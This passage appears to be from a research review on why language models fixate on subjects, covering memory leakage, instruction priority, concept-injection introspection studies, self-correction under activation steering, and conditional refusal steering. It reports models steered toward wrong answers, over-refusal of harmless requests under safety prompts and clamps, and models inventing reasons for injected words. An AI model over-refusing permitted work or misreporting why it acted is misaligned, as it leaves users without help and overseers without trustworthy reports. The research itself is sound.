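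On questions entirely outside the user's interests, a judge model scored how well each answer avoided unnecessary personal references. Without any memories, GPT-4o mini had nothing personal to mention and scored almost 100 out of 100. With a simple system that looks up past conversations, it scored 78. With three more elaborate memory systems, which summarize or organize information about the user, it scored between 38 and 48. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell further, to 69 with the simple system and between 26 and 32 with the others. Across all the questions, including tests of flattery and repetition, memory lowered average scores by 26% to 61%.

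Part of the problem was that the memory systems supplied memories even when none were related to the question. When a system has just looked up the user's cooking habits and placed them beside the question, a model can reasonably assume they matter. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave each memory token more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. That fits any of the three explanations, since attention weights don't show why a model attends to something.

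Reminding the model to check whether the memories were relevant raised its scores, but lowered its score on a separate test of remembering the user correctly. Across the methods the researchers tried, the largest gain was 20% and the largest loss was 8.5%. If the model had used irrelevant memories only because it assumed they mattered, a reminder should have fixed most of the problem. The limited gain suggests either that association also contributed or that the model couldn't tell which memories were relevant.

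These two possibilities call for different tests. *PersistBench* (2026) includes 200 samples with unnecessary memories from another part of the user's life, and another 100 in which the model needs a memory to answer well. A model that ignored all memories would do well on the first set and fail the second. The Eiffel Tower experiment and AxBench did not balance two kinds of sample in this way.

### An instruction's authority and its presence

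An instruction can affect an answer because the model gives it priority over other instructions, or simply because its words are in the prompt. Developers generally intend the system prompt to outrank the user's messages. If models reliably applied that ranking, fixation caused by a system prompt might result from giving the operator's instructions too much priority.

Many models don't reliably follow the higher-priority instruction when two conflict. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models pairs of conflicting instructions, and most followed the higher-priority one in only 10% to 46% of cases. Llama-70B, at 16%, did only slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter version, at 10%. *IHEval* (2025) added a paragraph to the prompt stating the priority order, with the system prompt first and the user second, and found no noticeable improvement.

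A model that often disobeys its system prompt may give that prompt no special authority, or it may prefer one of the conflicting instructions wherever it appears. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated these explanations by testing 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. They first put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then put both in the user's message to remove the difference in authority.

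When there was no conflict, all eight models followed at least 94% of the instructions. When instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than when both instructions were in the user's message. Two other models gave the system prompt extra weight, and two gave it almost no extra weight. The remaining three followed an instruction less often when it came from the system prompt, with the largest drop, 29 points, in Llama-3.1-8B.

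Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models that gave the system prompt no real extra weight, probably because its standard format merges the system prompt into the user's message. Holtzman and West tested a model of the same family and size, and its stories leaked the secret words at a rate of 83% to 84%. This is only one model, but it suggests that a word's presence in the prompt can be enough to cause strong leakage, even if the model doesn't treat the system prompt as a higher authority.

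Moving the secret word between the system prompt and the user's message gives less clear evidence. In all five models that Holtzman and West tested this way, the word leaked more from the user's message. If words leaked in proportion to the official authority of their source, the word should have leaked more from the system prompt. But in the user's message, the word was also closer to the request for a story, and the request for secrecy presumably moved with it. A model that gives less weight to users' instructions may have followed the request for secrecy less closely. The result could therefore reflect distance, authority or both.

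A test of priority also differs from a test of relevance in that the model must reject one of two conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in prose. A model can follow an instruction about bridges and still answer a question about lunch money, so it doesn't have to rank the two. Even a model that ranked every instruction correctly could therefore still mention the bridge.

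### Why a clamped feature tells little about instructions

Clamping a feature for a subject can't test any of the three explanations. When Anthropic clamped the bridge feature, Claude had no instruction whose scope it could misjudge and no irrelevant sentence to ignore. A steered model might mention the bridge even after the user forbids it, but that would show how strong the clamp is compared with one instruction, not how the model weighs two pieces of text.

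Association may still link prompting and feature steering. The word "bridge" in a prompt could activate the same feature that a researcher would clamp, and later layers would then respond similarly. But a researcher sets the feature's strength directly when clamping it, whereas its strength under a prompt depends on how the model processes the words, including how much it discounts them.

Steering can help explain how models weigh instructions if it targets the weighing itself. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a classifier could predict from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, before the model wrote anything, whether it would follow the system prompt or the user. The classifier was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for predictions based only on which instructions conflicted and how they were worded. The researchers then steered the model toward following the system prompt on four kinds of conflict,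 without introducing a new subject. Among answers that weren't garbled, the share that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%.

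## Whether a model notices that a subject is intruding

A prompted model can in principle explain why it keeps mentioning a bridge, because the instruction is in its context. A steered model has no such instruction, so to report the intrusion it must either infer it from what it has already written or draw on some trace in its activations. Researchers have looked for such a trace by adding a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detects anything. They have also counted how often a steered model breaks off and returns to the question.

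### Anecdotes from the public cases

Grok's explanations of its own behavior contradicted one another. Golden Gate Claude justified the name it gave a pelican by citing the bird's color. The clamp was the more likely cause, but nothing in the conversation mentioned it.

*Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a post from the NeuroAI Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, likens Golden Gate Claude's answers to symptoms of dementia. Claude 3 Opus was shown a selection of the answers, presented as a neurologist's interview with a patient, and asked for a diagnosis. It listed lack of insight and perseveration, meaning that the patient kept returning to the bridge after the conversation had moved on.

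Perseveration is a fair description of topic fixation. The evidence for "lack of insight" is much weaker, because the author picked the examples by hand and had told Opus that the speaker had dementia. To find out what a steered model can report, researchers would need to ask it directly, with and without steering.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a concept injected into their activations. Anthropic first published the experiments in October 2025. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.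 On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations, starting just before the question and continuing to the end of the answer.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, affirmed that a concept had been injected, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters for topic fixation because a model that has written three sentences about bread could infer from its own text, as any reader could, that something is pushing it toward bread.

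Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

A steered model's reports of an injected concept don't seem to come from a general tendency to answer yes. When Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, the rate of yes answers didn't rise. The model also reported injections on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests that it wasn't claiming detections just to bring up its subject.

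The result depended heavily on the strength of the injection. When the injection was weak, the model usually denied it. Sometimes the denial contained the concept, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was strong, the model wrote about the concept and no longer reported anything unusual. With "vegetables", it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me." Golden Gate Claude's claim to be the bridge resembles these answers, so its clamp may have been too strong for it to report the intrusion, but nobody has published the test on that model.

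Opus 4.1 also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave answers that suggested detection on 2 of 50 trials. A user who complains that a chatbot keeps changing the subject usually gives it no more information than that question did.

The experiments measure whether a model's reports depend on the injected vector, not whether the model has subjective experience. Lindsey cautions that details such as a thought feeling "overly intense" may be made up.

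### When an injected word passes as intended

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests why a steered model might not treat its subject as an intrusion. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". The model normally called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector while the model was processing the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the "bread" vector after the forced answer.

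The model therefore seems to judge whether a word was its own partly by checking earlier activations, which steering changes. If a clamp makes the model mention the bridge, that mention could pass the same check, and we would then expect an explanation like the one about the pelican's color. This is an extrapolation, because Lindsey tested single words, not long answers under a clamp.

### Detecting something without knowing what

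Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

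The models were much worse at naming the concept, with at most 13.9% and 12.9% correct. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it could identify the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is off but not what it is. On this view, the correct names come from ordinary steering, which makes the injected word more likely in the answer. So a steered model that names the bridge when asked about its thoughts does not show that it detected the bridge.

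Some of the detections are also doubtful. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. It reported its own injection more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its answers. In smaller models, that tendency may explain all the apparent detections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that stronger injections made small models more inclined to answer yes in general, without making them more sensitive to the injection itself.

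*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected vector. A set of features in later layers promotes the answer "No" by default. Features just after the injection respond to many different injected vectors and suppress that default. The ability comes from post-training. Before post-training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

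The same training also seems to teach models to deny having internal states. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its activations contain no trace of the injection.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between activations and answers in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They steered the model only during an earlier exchange and stopped before asking about it, so the model could not be responding to ongoing steering. It almost always answered no, although its middle layers favored yes. Adding a document explaining how such detection could work raised the probability of yes from 0.3% to 39.9% when the model had been steered, but only to 0.8% when it had not.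 In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so there is no reliable way to get a steered model to report the steering.

### Telling an instruction from an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel make the closest comparison of the two routes in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They argue that in Lindsey's design, "something was injected" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. So they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt opened by telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every response. The prompted Eiffel Tower model was given much the same instruction.

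Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these prompted trials as injections when the only options were an injection or nothing. When Singh and colleagues added prompt manipulation as a third option, the models still failed to distinguish it from injection. Llama performed near chance and favored injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

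This undercuts the assumption that a prompted model will point to its instruction. The instruction was a few lines above the question, but the models often didn't choose it as the explanation. The test may understate what they could do, though. Their answer was the first token they produced, so they couldn't review the prompt in writing first. The instructions also included "You can't stop thinking about" the concept, which sounds a lot like a description of an injected thought. Asking a prompted model and a steered model why they keep mentioning a subject, and letting both answer freely, would be closer to what a user does.

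A model can have a prompted subject active in its middle layers with practically no effect on the text, and a report of this kind wouldn't reveal this ability. Lindsey told models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while copying an unrelated sentence. Opus 4.1's activations moved toward the word's vector in the middle of the network but returned to normal by the final layer.

### Returning to the question in mid-answer

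Correcting an intrusion is separate from reporting it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models for 38 everyday explanations, such as how to organize a closet, while steering them toward an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. They set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

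In one answer, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered toward the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second still made a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics, so the restart reduced the effect of steering but did not remove it.

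Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved in about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Gemma 2, each recovered in less than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 answers generated without steering contained a restart. Recovery was most common at steering strengths slightly below the chosen setting. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering led to repetition.

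McKenzie and colleagues looked for features that might be involved by comparing ordinary answers with answers they had paired with the wrong questions. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. They then steered Llama-3.3-70B with those features held at zero and, in another test, with an instruction to "stop and force yourself to get back on track" if the model noticed that it was going off topic.

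| Steered Llama-3.3-70B | Answers with a restart | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 comparable random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Self-checking instruction added | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The selected features contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. The features don't seem to be dedicated to detecting off-topic text. Their automatically generated labels include hesitation in speech, document formatting and transitions between list items. About half of the features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text. A check on 20 new questions adds little evidence, because recoveries fell only from about 12 in 239 answers to about 9 in 238.

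The self-checking instruction quadrupled the number of restarts, but the share that improved the answer stayed at about half. McKenzie and colleagues note that the instruction may simply make phrases like "wait" more likely. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also increased restarts without improving their success rate. Still, a single sentence in the prompt brought the recovery rate to nearly 15% while steering continued, so an instruction can partly counteract a steered feature.

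### What triggers a restart

Off-topic text can prompt a model to restart its answer even without any trace of steering in the activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic answers that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering, and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Steering made restarts both rarer and less successful. The steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions, and roughly 50% of its restarts improved the answer.

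It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the same vector is still being added at every token. The relevant sentences it has just written should help. To measure how much, the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic passage as long as its own corrected text and let it continue. On a simple relevance scale, these continuations scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 when the model started from nothing. The text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5.

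McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery, and leave open whether some internal resistance accounts for the rest. Selection could explain part of the remainder. They counted an episode as a recovery only if the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the corrected text was selected for improvement, unlike the fresh continuations. Comparing the fresh continuations with all restarts, including failed ones, would remove that advantage.

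A model might detect steering and still not correct itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. After the training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injected concepts that it hadn't been trained on, up from 7.9%, with no false alarms. They then steered five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions. Qwen gave the intended wrong answer 34.8% of the time, up from 21.2% before the training, and the other four also became easier to steer.

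Detection clearly did not protect these models. The evidence that it made them more vulnerable is weaker. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen model's answers were incoherent, so they could not contain the intended wrong answer. The fine-tuned models stayed fluent, which gave them more opportunities to produce it. Fine-tuning also damaged some models' general abilities, which could have made them easier to mislead.

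### Whether correction explains clamping's advantage

The Eiffel Tower experimenters suspected that a steered model's self-correction might be why clamping produced more mentions of the tower than addition did. Explicit restarts are too rare to explain the difference. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different features and a different layer. Even if every restart removed the tower and clamping prevented all restarts, the average grade for including the tower would rise by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. The actual rise would be smaller, because a restarted answer would usually still mention the tower before the restart.

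Later layers might instead weaken the subject without any comment in the text, but McKenzie and colleagues did not measure this. Clamping a feature at one layer can't overwrite a correction made in a later layer. Such a correction can lower the feature's own value at the clamped layer only by changing the text, because information within the network flows only from earlier layers to later ones. On text that doesn't activate the feature, clamping and addition make the same change, so later layers should counteract both equally.

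The idea could still hold, but only for text that is already about the tower, where addition raises the feature higher than clamping does. If later layers counteract the higher value much more strongly, the answer could contain more about the tower under clamping, even though clamping adds less to the feature.

McKenzie and colleagues steered only by addition, so they did not measure resistance under a clamp. An experiment could give both versions of the model the same half-written answer about the tower and compare the later layers. If the narrower idea is right, some features there should counteract the tower more strongly under addition, and switching them off should remove most of clamping's advantage. The experiment should also test a weaker addition, matched to the average amount the clamp adds. If that did as well as the clamp, the advantage would come from avoiding excessive steering,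 and self-correction would not be needed to explain it.

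## Keeping an intended change from spreading

The effect of a prompt or steering vector spreads less when something limits where it applies. A prompt can include a scope clause such as "only when relevant", which the model has to interpret. A steering vector can be paired with a detector that switches it on only for some inputs. Both limits tend to work on questions unrelated to the target and to fail more often on questions that merely resemble it.

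### Scope clauses

OpenAI's instruction against goblins makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant, but the company hasn't published how well this exception works. Few studies have tested such limits directly. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) tried to make models answer questions in one domain, such as health, and refuse all others. They compared steering with a prompt that stated this rule, and steering enforced it better in most domains. But they plot the prompted result as a single average, so readers can't see where the prompt failed, and a different wording might have worked better.

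O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far the effect of a safety instruction spreads to questions that only sound dangerous. Their system prompt advised Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to consider the safety implications before responding. They compared this prompt with clamping an SAE feature that makes the model refuse. The harmless requests came from Wild Guard, which includes some that imitate the style of attacks on chatbots, and XSTest, which uses alarming words innocently, as in "How can I kill a Python process?"

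| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Exam accuracy (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% |

The system prompt had almost no effect on exam questions, but it more than doubled refusals on XSTest, where it did worse than the clamp. The clamp affected everything, including math questions that nobody would refuse. It also stopped far more harmful requests than the prompt did, so the table doesn't show which intervention would have fewer side effects for the same benefit. Someone who tested the prompt only on exam questions would have wrongly concluded that its effects stayed within the intended scope.

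A scope clause should therefore say what to do in borderline cases instead of relying on the word "relevant". For example, it might tell the model to mention the bridge when someone asks what to see in San Francisco, but not when someone asks how suspension bridges work. Even a precise clause may not be enough, because words in a prompt can make related words more likely even when the prompt forbids them. Hu and colleagues added what amounts to a scope clause, a reminder to check whether stored memories were relevant, and it brought only a limited gain.

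### Conditional steering

Lee and colleagues developed Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which uses the model's own activations to detect when to steer. CAST uses an ordinary steering vector, called the behavior vector $v$, and a condition vector $c$ that distinguishes inputs that call for steering from those that don't. To find $c$, the researchers ran both kinds of prompt through the model, averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, and took the direction along which the centered averages varied most.

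When a new prompt arrives, the detector measures how closely the activations $h$ line up with $c$ and compares the result with a threshold $\theta$. Leaving out a small nonlinear adjustment, the rule is

$$s = \frac{|h^\top c|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}, \qquad h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } s > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An automated search picks the layer to read, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. These settings don't transfer between models. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for one model and between 0.4 and 0.6 for another.

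CAST runs this check once, on the prompt, and if the condition is met, it adds the vector at every later token. A false trigger therefore affects the whole answer. Long conversations could also cause false triggers, because the prompt includes the earlier exchanges. After ten questions about a trip to San Francisco, a question about lunch might still trigger a travel detector.

Lee and colleagues tested the method with a vector that makes models refuse and a detector for harmful requests. They used 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the detector. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused and the percentage of harmful prompts not refused.

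| Model | Harmless refused, no edit | Harmless refused, always steered | Harmless refused, with detector | Harmful missed, always steered | Harmful missed, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Danube 3 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| OLMo | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 13.8 |
| Zephyr | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 11.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 16.7 |
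| Qwen 1.5 32B | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 16.7 |

The detector removed nearly all of the spread. Most of the models refused almost everything without it. Adding it brought the refusal rate on harmless prompts down to at most 6.6 percentage points above the unedited model's, but also let through 9% to 30% of harmful prompts.

These figures mix the detector's errors with the vector's. Danube missed 22.9% of harmful prompts even when the researchers steered every prompt, so most of its misses come from a weak vector. A false trigger also doesn't show up in the table if the model answers anyway. Logging how often the detector fires separately from what the model then does would help distinguish the two kinds of error.

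The test was also easy, because the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions that had also supplied the harmless examples for building the detector. Lee and colleagues found signs that limiting a model to one domain is harder when the categories are similar. It worked better for hate speech, which is quite unlike the other categories they tested, than for legal opinions, which overlap with them more.

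### Lookalikes and thresholds

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in an independent test, *SteeringSafety*. They steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured what else changed across 18 datasets. Steering gated by a CAST-style detector usually worked about as well as ungated steering tuned for the largest effect, and had fewer side effects. The exception was bias, where the questions looked so much like the ordinary prompts used for calibration that the detector fired when it shouldn't have.

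The detector also can't prevent side effects on the inputs where it fires, because it only controls which answers are steered and doesn't change the vector itself. With one type of hallucination steering, Llama-3.1-8B became more biased and made worse moral judgments even with the detector in place.

A detector can handle lookalikes better when it has been trained on them. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), steering every prompt made a model refuse 86.0% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. When a detector chose which prompts to steer, the model refused 12.0%, the same as without steering. But these prompts came from the distribution used to train the detector, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar lookalikes. It is sensible to include lookalikes among the detector's negative training examples and test it on a different kind.

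A detector can also turn on a clamped SAE feature only when it is needed, unlike the constant clamp in Golden Gate Claude. In an initial study, O'Brien and colleagues combined their refusal clamp on Phi-3 Mini with a prompt classifier. They argue that steering only when necessary can avoid the loss of general performance, and suggest reserving the clamp for prompts on which the classifier is uncertain. In the same paper, turning up a philosophy feature without this gating made Phi-3 Mini bring philosophy into unrelated answers, one of which credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

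Someone still has to choose the threshold, and reducing false triggers generally means more misses. From the thresholds that trigger on no more than 5% of harmless prompts, *REACT* (2026) chooses the one that catches the most harmful prompts. A detector fails if it catches fewer than 60% of harmful prompts, as one of them did. Fixing the rule in advance is good practice, but *REACT* applied it to only 90 harmless prompts, so the 5% limit allows at most four false triggers. Four in 90 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

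Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on how rare the relevant questions are. For a rare subject, the false-trigger rate matters much more than the miss rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a travel company's assistant answers a million questions, 1% of them about San Francisco, and that a detector switches on a bridge vector. The detector misses 15% of the relevant questions and fires on 2% of the others. If every trigger produces a mention, the bridge appears in 8,500 answers where it belongs and 19,800 where it doesn't, so 70% of mentions are leakage. Reducing the false-trigger rate to 0.2% would cut that share to 19%.

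### Turning a subject down

The same approach can suppress a subject instead of adding one. Like Heyman and Vandeputte's gate, some newer methods check the activations at every token rather than once per prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), or DSAS, replaces CAST's yes-or-no decision with a steering strength that depends on how clearly the unwanted behavior is present.

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, also limit which of the numbers in the activations the vector may change. They write the edit as

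$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate $g(h)$ comes from CAST or DSAS and decides whether to steer. Each $m$ is a list of ones and zeros. A number gets a one in $m^{\text{sep}}$ if its values reliably differ between text about the subject and other text. It gets a one in $m^{\text{post}}$ if its current value is more typical of text about the subject. The vector changes only the numbers that pass both tests.

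The researchers used this to try to remove seven everyday subjects, including football, babies and churches, while allowing only a small loss of general ability. On Gemma-3 4B, CAST alone reduced the subject to 64.7% of its original level, and adding the two masks reduced it to 49.5%. In both cases, the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. On Qwen-3 1.7B, the masks helped less, lowering the level from 66.8% to 61.4%.

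These gates also respond whenever the subject is present, even if the question calls for it. They would suppress the goblins in a fantasy game, just as clamping a goblin feature to zero would.

### Repairing one style without losing another

Even a simple style request can change things it doesn't mention. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to answer in each of 13 styles that researchers commonly request in prompts, such as friendly, expert and efficient. A judge model then compared each answer with a neutral answer of similar length on all 13 styles. If the prompt didn't affect a style, the prompted answers should win half of the comparisons on that style. On average, the win rate for styles the prompt didn't request was 16.6 percentage points away from 50%.

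In everyday conversation, six of the eight models gave less professional answers when asked to be friendly. Llama-3.1-8B's friendly answers seemed more professional than its neutral ones in only 37.6% of comparisons. Asking for helpful answers also made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing answers made them less helpful.

The researchers then tried to repair one prominent side effect for each model in each of two settings, everyday conversation and task requests. They compared four remedies:

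- a prompt that names both styles, such as "Please be friendly but professional", or "but not" when the side effect was an unwanted increase
- a steering vector for the affected style, added while the prompt requests only the main one
- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that the two-style prompt had produced
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer those answers to the ones from the single-style prompt

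In the table, a repair succeeds if the affected style's win rate ends up on the desired side of 50%. The requested style is lost if its win rate falls below 50%, meaning the answers no longer show it more than neutral answers do.

| Remedy | Change in affected style, in the desired direction | Change in requested style | Repairs that succeeded | Cases where the requested style was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
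| Two-style prompt | +28.5 points | −13.5 points | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Steering | +19.2 | −21.9 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| SFT | +26.6 | −22.1 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DPO | +29.8 | −26.9 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The two-style prompt gave the best balance and needed no training. DPO had the largest average gain because it overshot in some cases, though it did almost nothing in others. For Qwen3.5-9B in everyday conversation, it raised the professional win rate from 15% to 89%, while for Gemma4-31B it raised the rate only from 16% to 17%. The comparison wasn't designed to favor prompting or training, but it isn't perfectly matched, since the prompting results include two models that the researchers couldn't steer or train.

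Some loss of the requested style is unavoidable. One model's friendly answers used words like "wonderful" and "lovely", and the repaired answers used fewer of them, which made them both more professional and less friendly. A subject is easier to separate, because leaving the bridge out of a recipe doesn't make the recipe worse or an answer about San Francisco less informative.

When editing a prompt, it's worth naming the behavior that should stay before trying steering or training, and then measuring both that behavior and the one being changed. Cho and colleagues tested only the first reply in each conversation, so their results don't show whether the repair lasts.

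### Forecasting what else will move

Nobody can write a clause or build a detector for a side effect they haven't thought of. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* provides the most systematic map of side effects so far. The researchers chose 67 behaviors, from explaining in depth to disclosing uncertainty, and built a steering vector for each. They kept the vectors that reliably changed the behavior they were built for, which left 52 each for Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then steered at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors from 1 to 4. Each entry in the resulting matrix is the slope of one behavior's score against steering strength, with steered behaviors as rows and scored behaviors as columns.

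On average, a vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviors, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. The number of behaviors affected also varied widely between vectors. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward taking initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent affected 9.

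A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Many vectors made the model either more elaborate or more terse, which changed a group of behaviors together. A tester should therefore check whether answers have changed in length or detail, whatever the edit was for.

The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of side effects. Many researchers check it, assuming that vectors pointing in different directions won't interfere. In these tests, cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. No symmetric measure could do well, because the side effects aren't symmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to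 26% of cases. This asymmetry also counts against the belief model's simple picture, in which the overlap between two directions determines how much each affects the other.

The researchers' own forecast needs only ordinary, unsteered answers. They learn a linear map $W$ that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steered layer, and for each behavior $j$ a probe $r_j$ that reads its score from the later layer. The predicted effect of steering along $v_i$ is

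$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j$$

In other words, the formula carries the vector forward through the model and checks how far it points toward behavior $j$ when it arrives.

For the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of side effects was much less accurate, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured rankings. Noise isn't the main reason, because repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. The size of an effect depended mostly on the affected behavior, since some behaviors change no matter what the researchers steer. A practitioner could keep a list of those behaviors and test them after every edit, using the forecast to decide which others to add. The forecast isn't accurate enough to replace testing, and it covers ways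 of answering rather than subjects such as bridges.

### Choosing the strength

Yang and colleagues found across many methods that stronger steering generally increases both the intended effect and the side effects. The safest setting is therefore the weakest one that works, which may vary by question. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a system that steers only when a classifier identifies a question as being about shutting down the model. The system then tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest that changes the response enough.

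Trying many strengths on every question takes a lot of compute. Fan and colleagues avoided most of it by using their classifier, which predicts from an answer's first few tokens whether steering will succeed. The first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the weight in its predictions when the vectors came from differences of averages. By trying the most promising strengths first, the researchers found about 98% of the successes of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as many tokens.

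The classifier is more useful for preventing broken answers than for ruling out leakage. It recognized 87% to 93% of the answers where steering was too strong, but mistook 20% to 37% of successful answers for ones in which the concept would not appear. On an unrelated question, that mistake would mean predicting that the bridge will not appear when it does. Someone could use the classifier to choose a steering strength but would still need to read finished answers to check for leakage.

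### Three kinds of specificity

The term "side effects" is so broad that a team can test for some and miss the ones that matter. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviors closely related to the one being changed. Robust specificity means it also keeps those related behaviors when the inputs differ from the ones used to build the edit.

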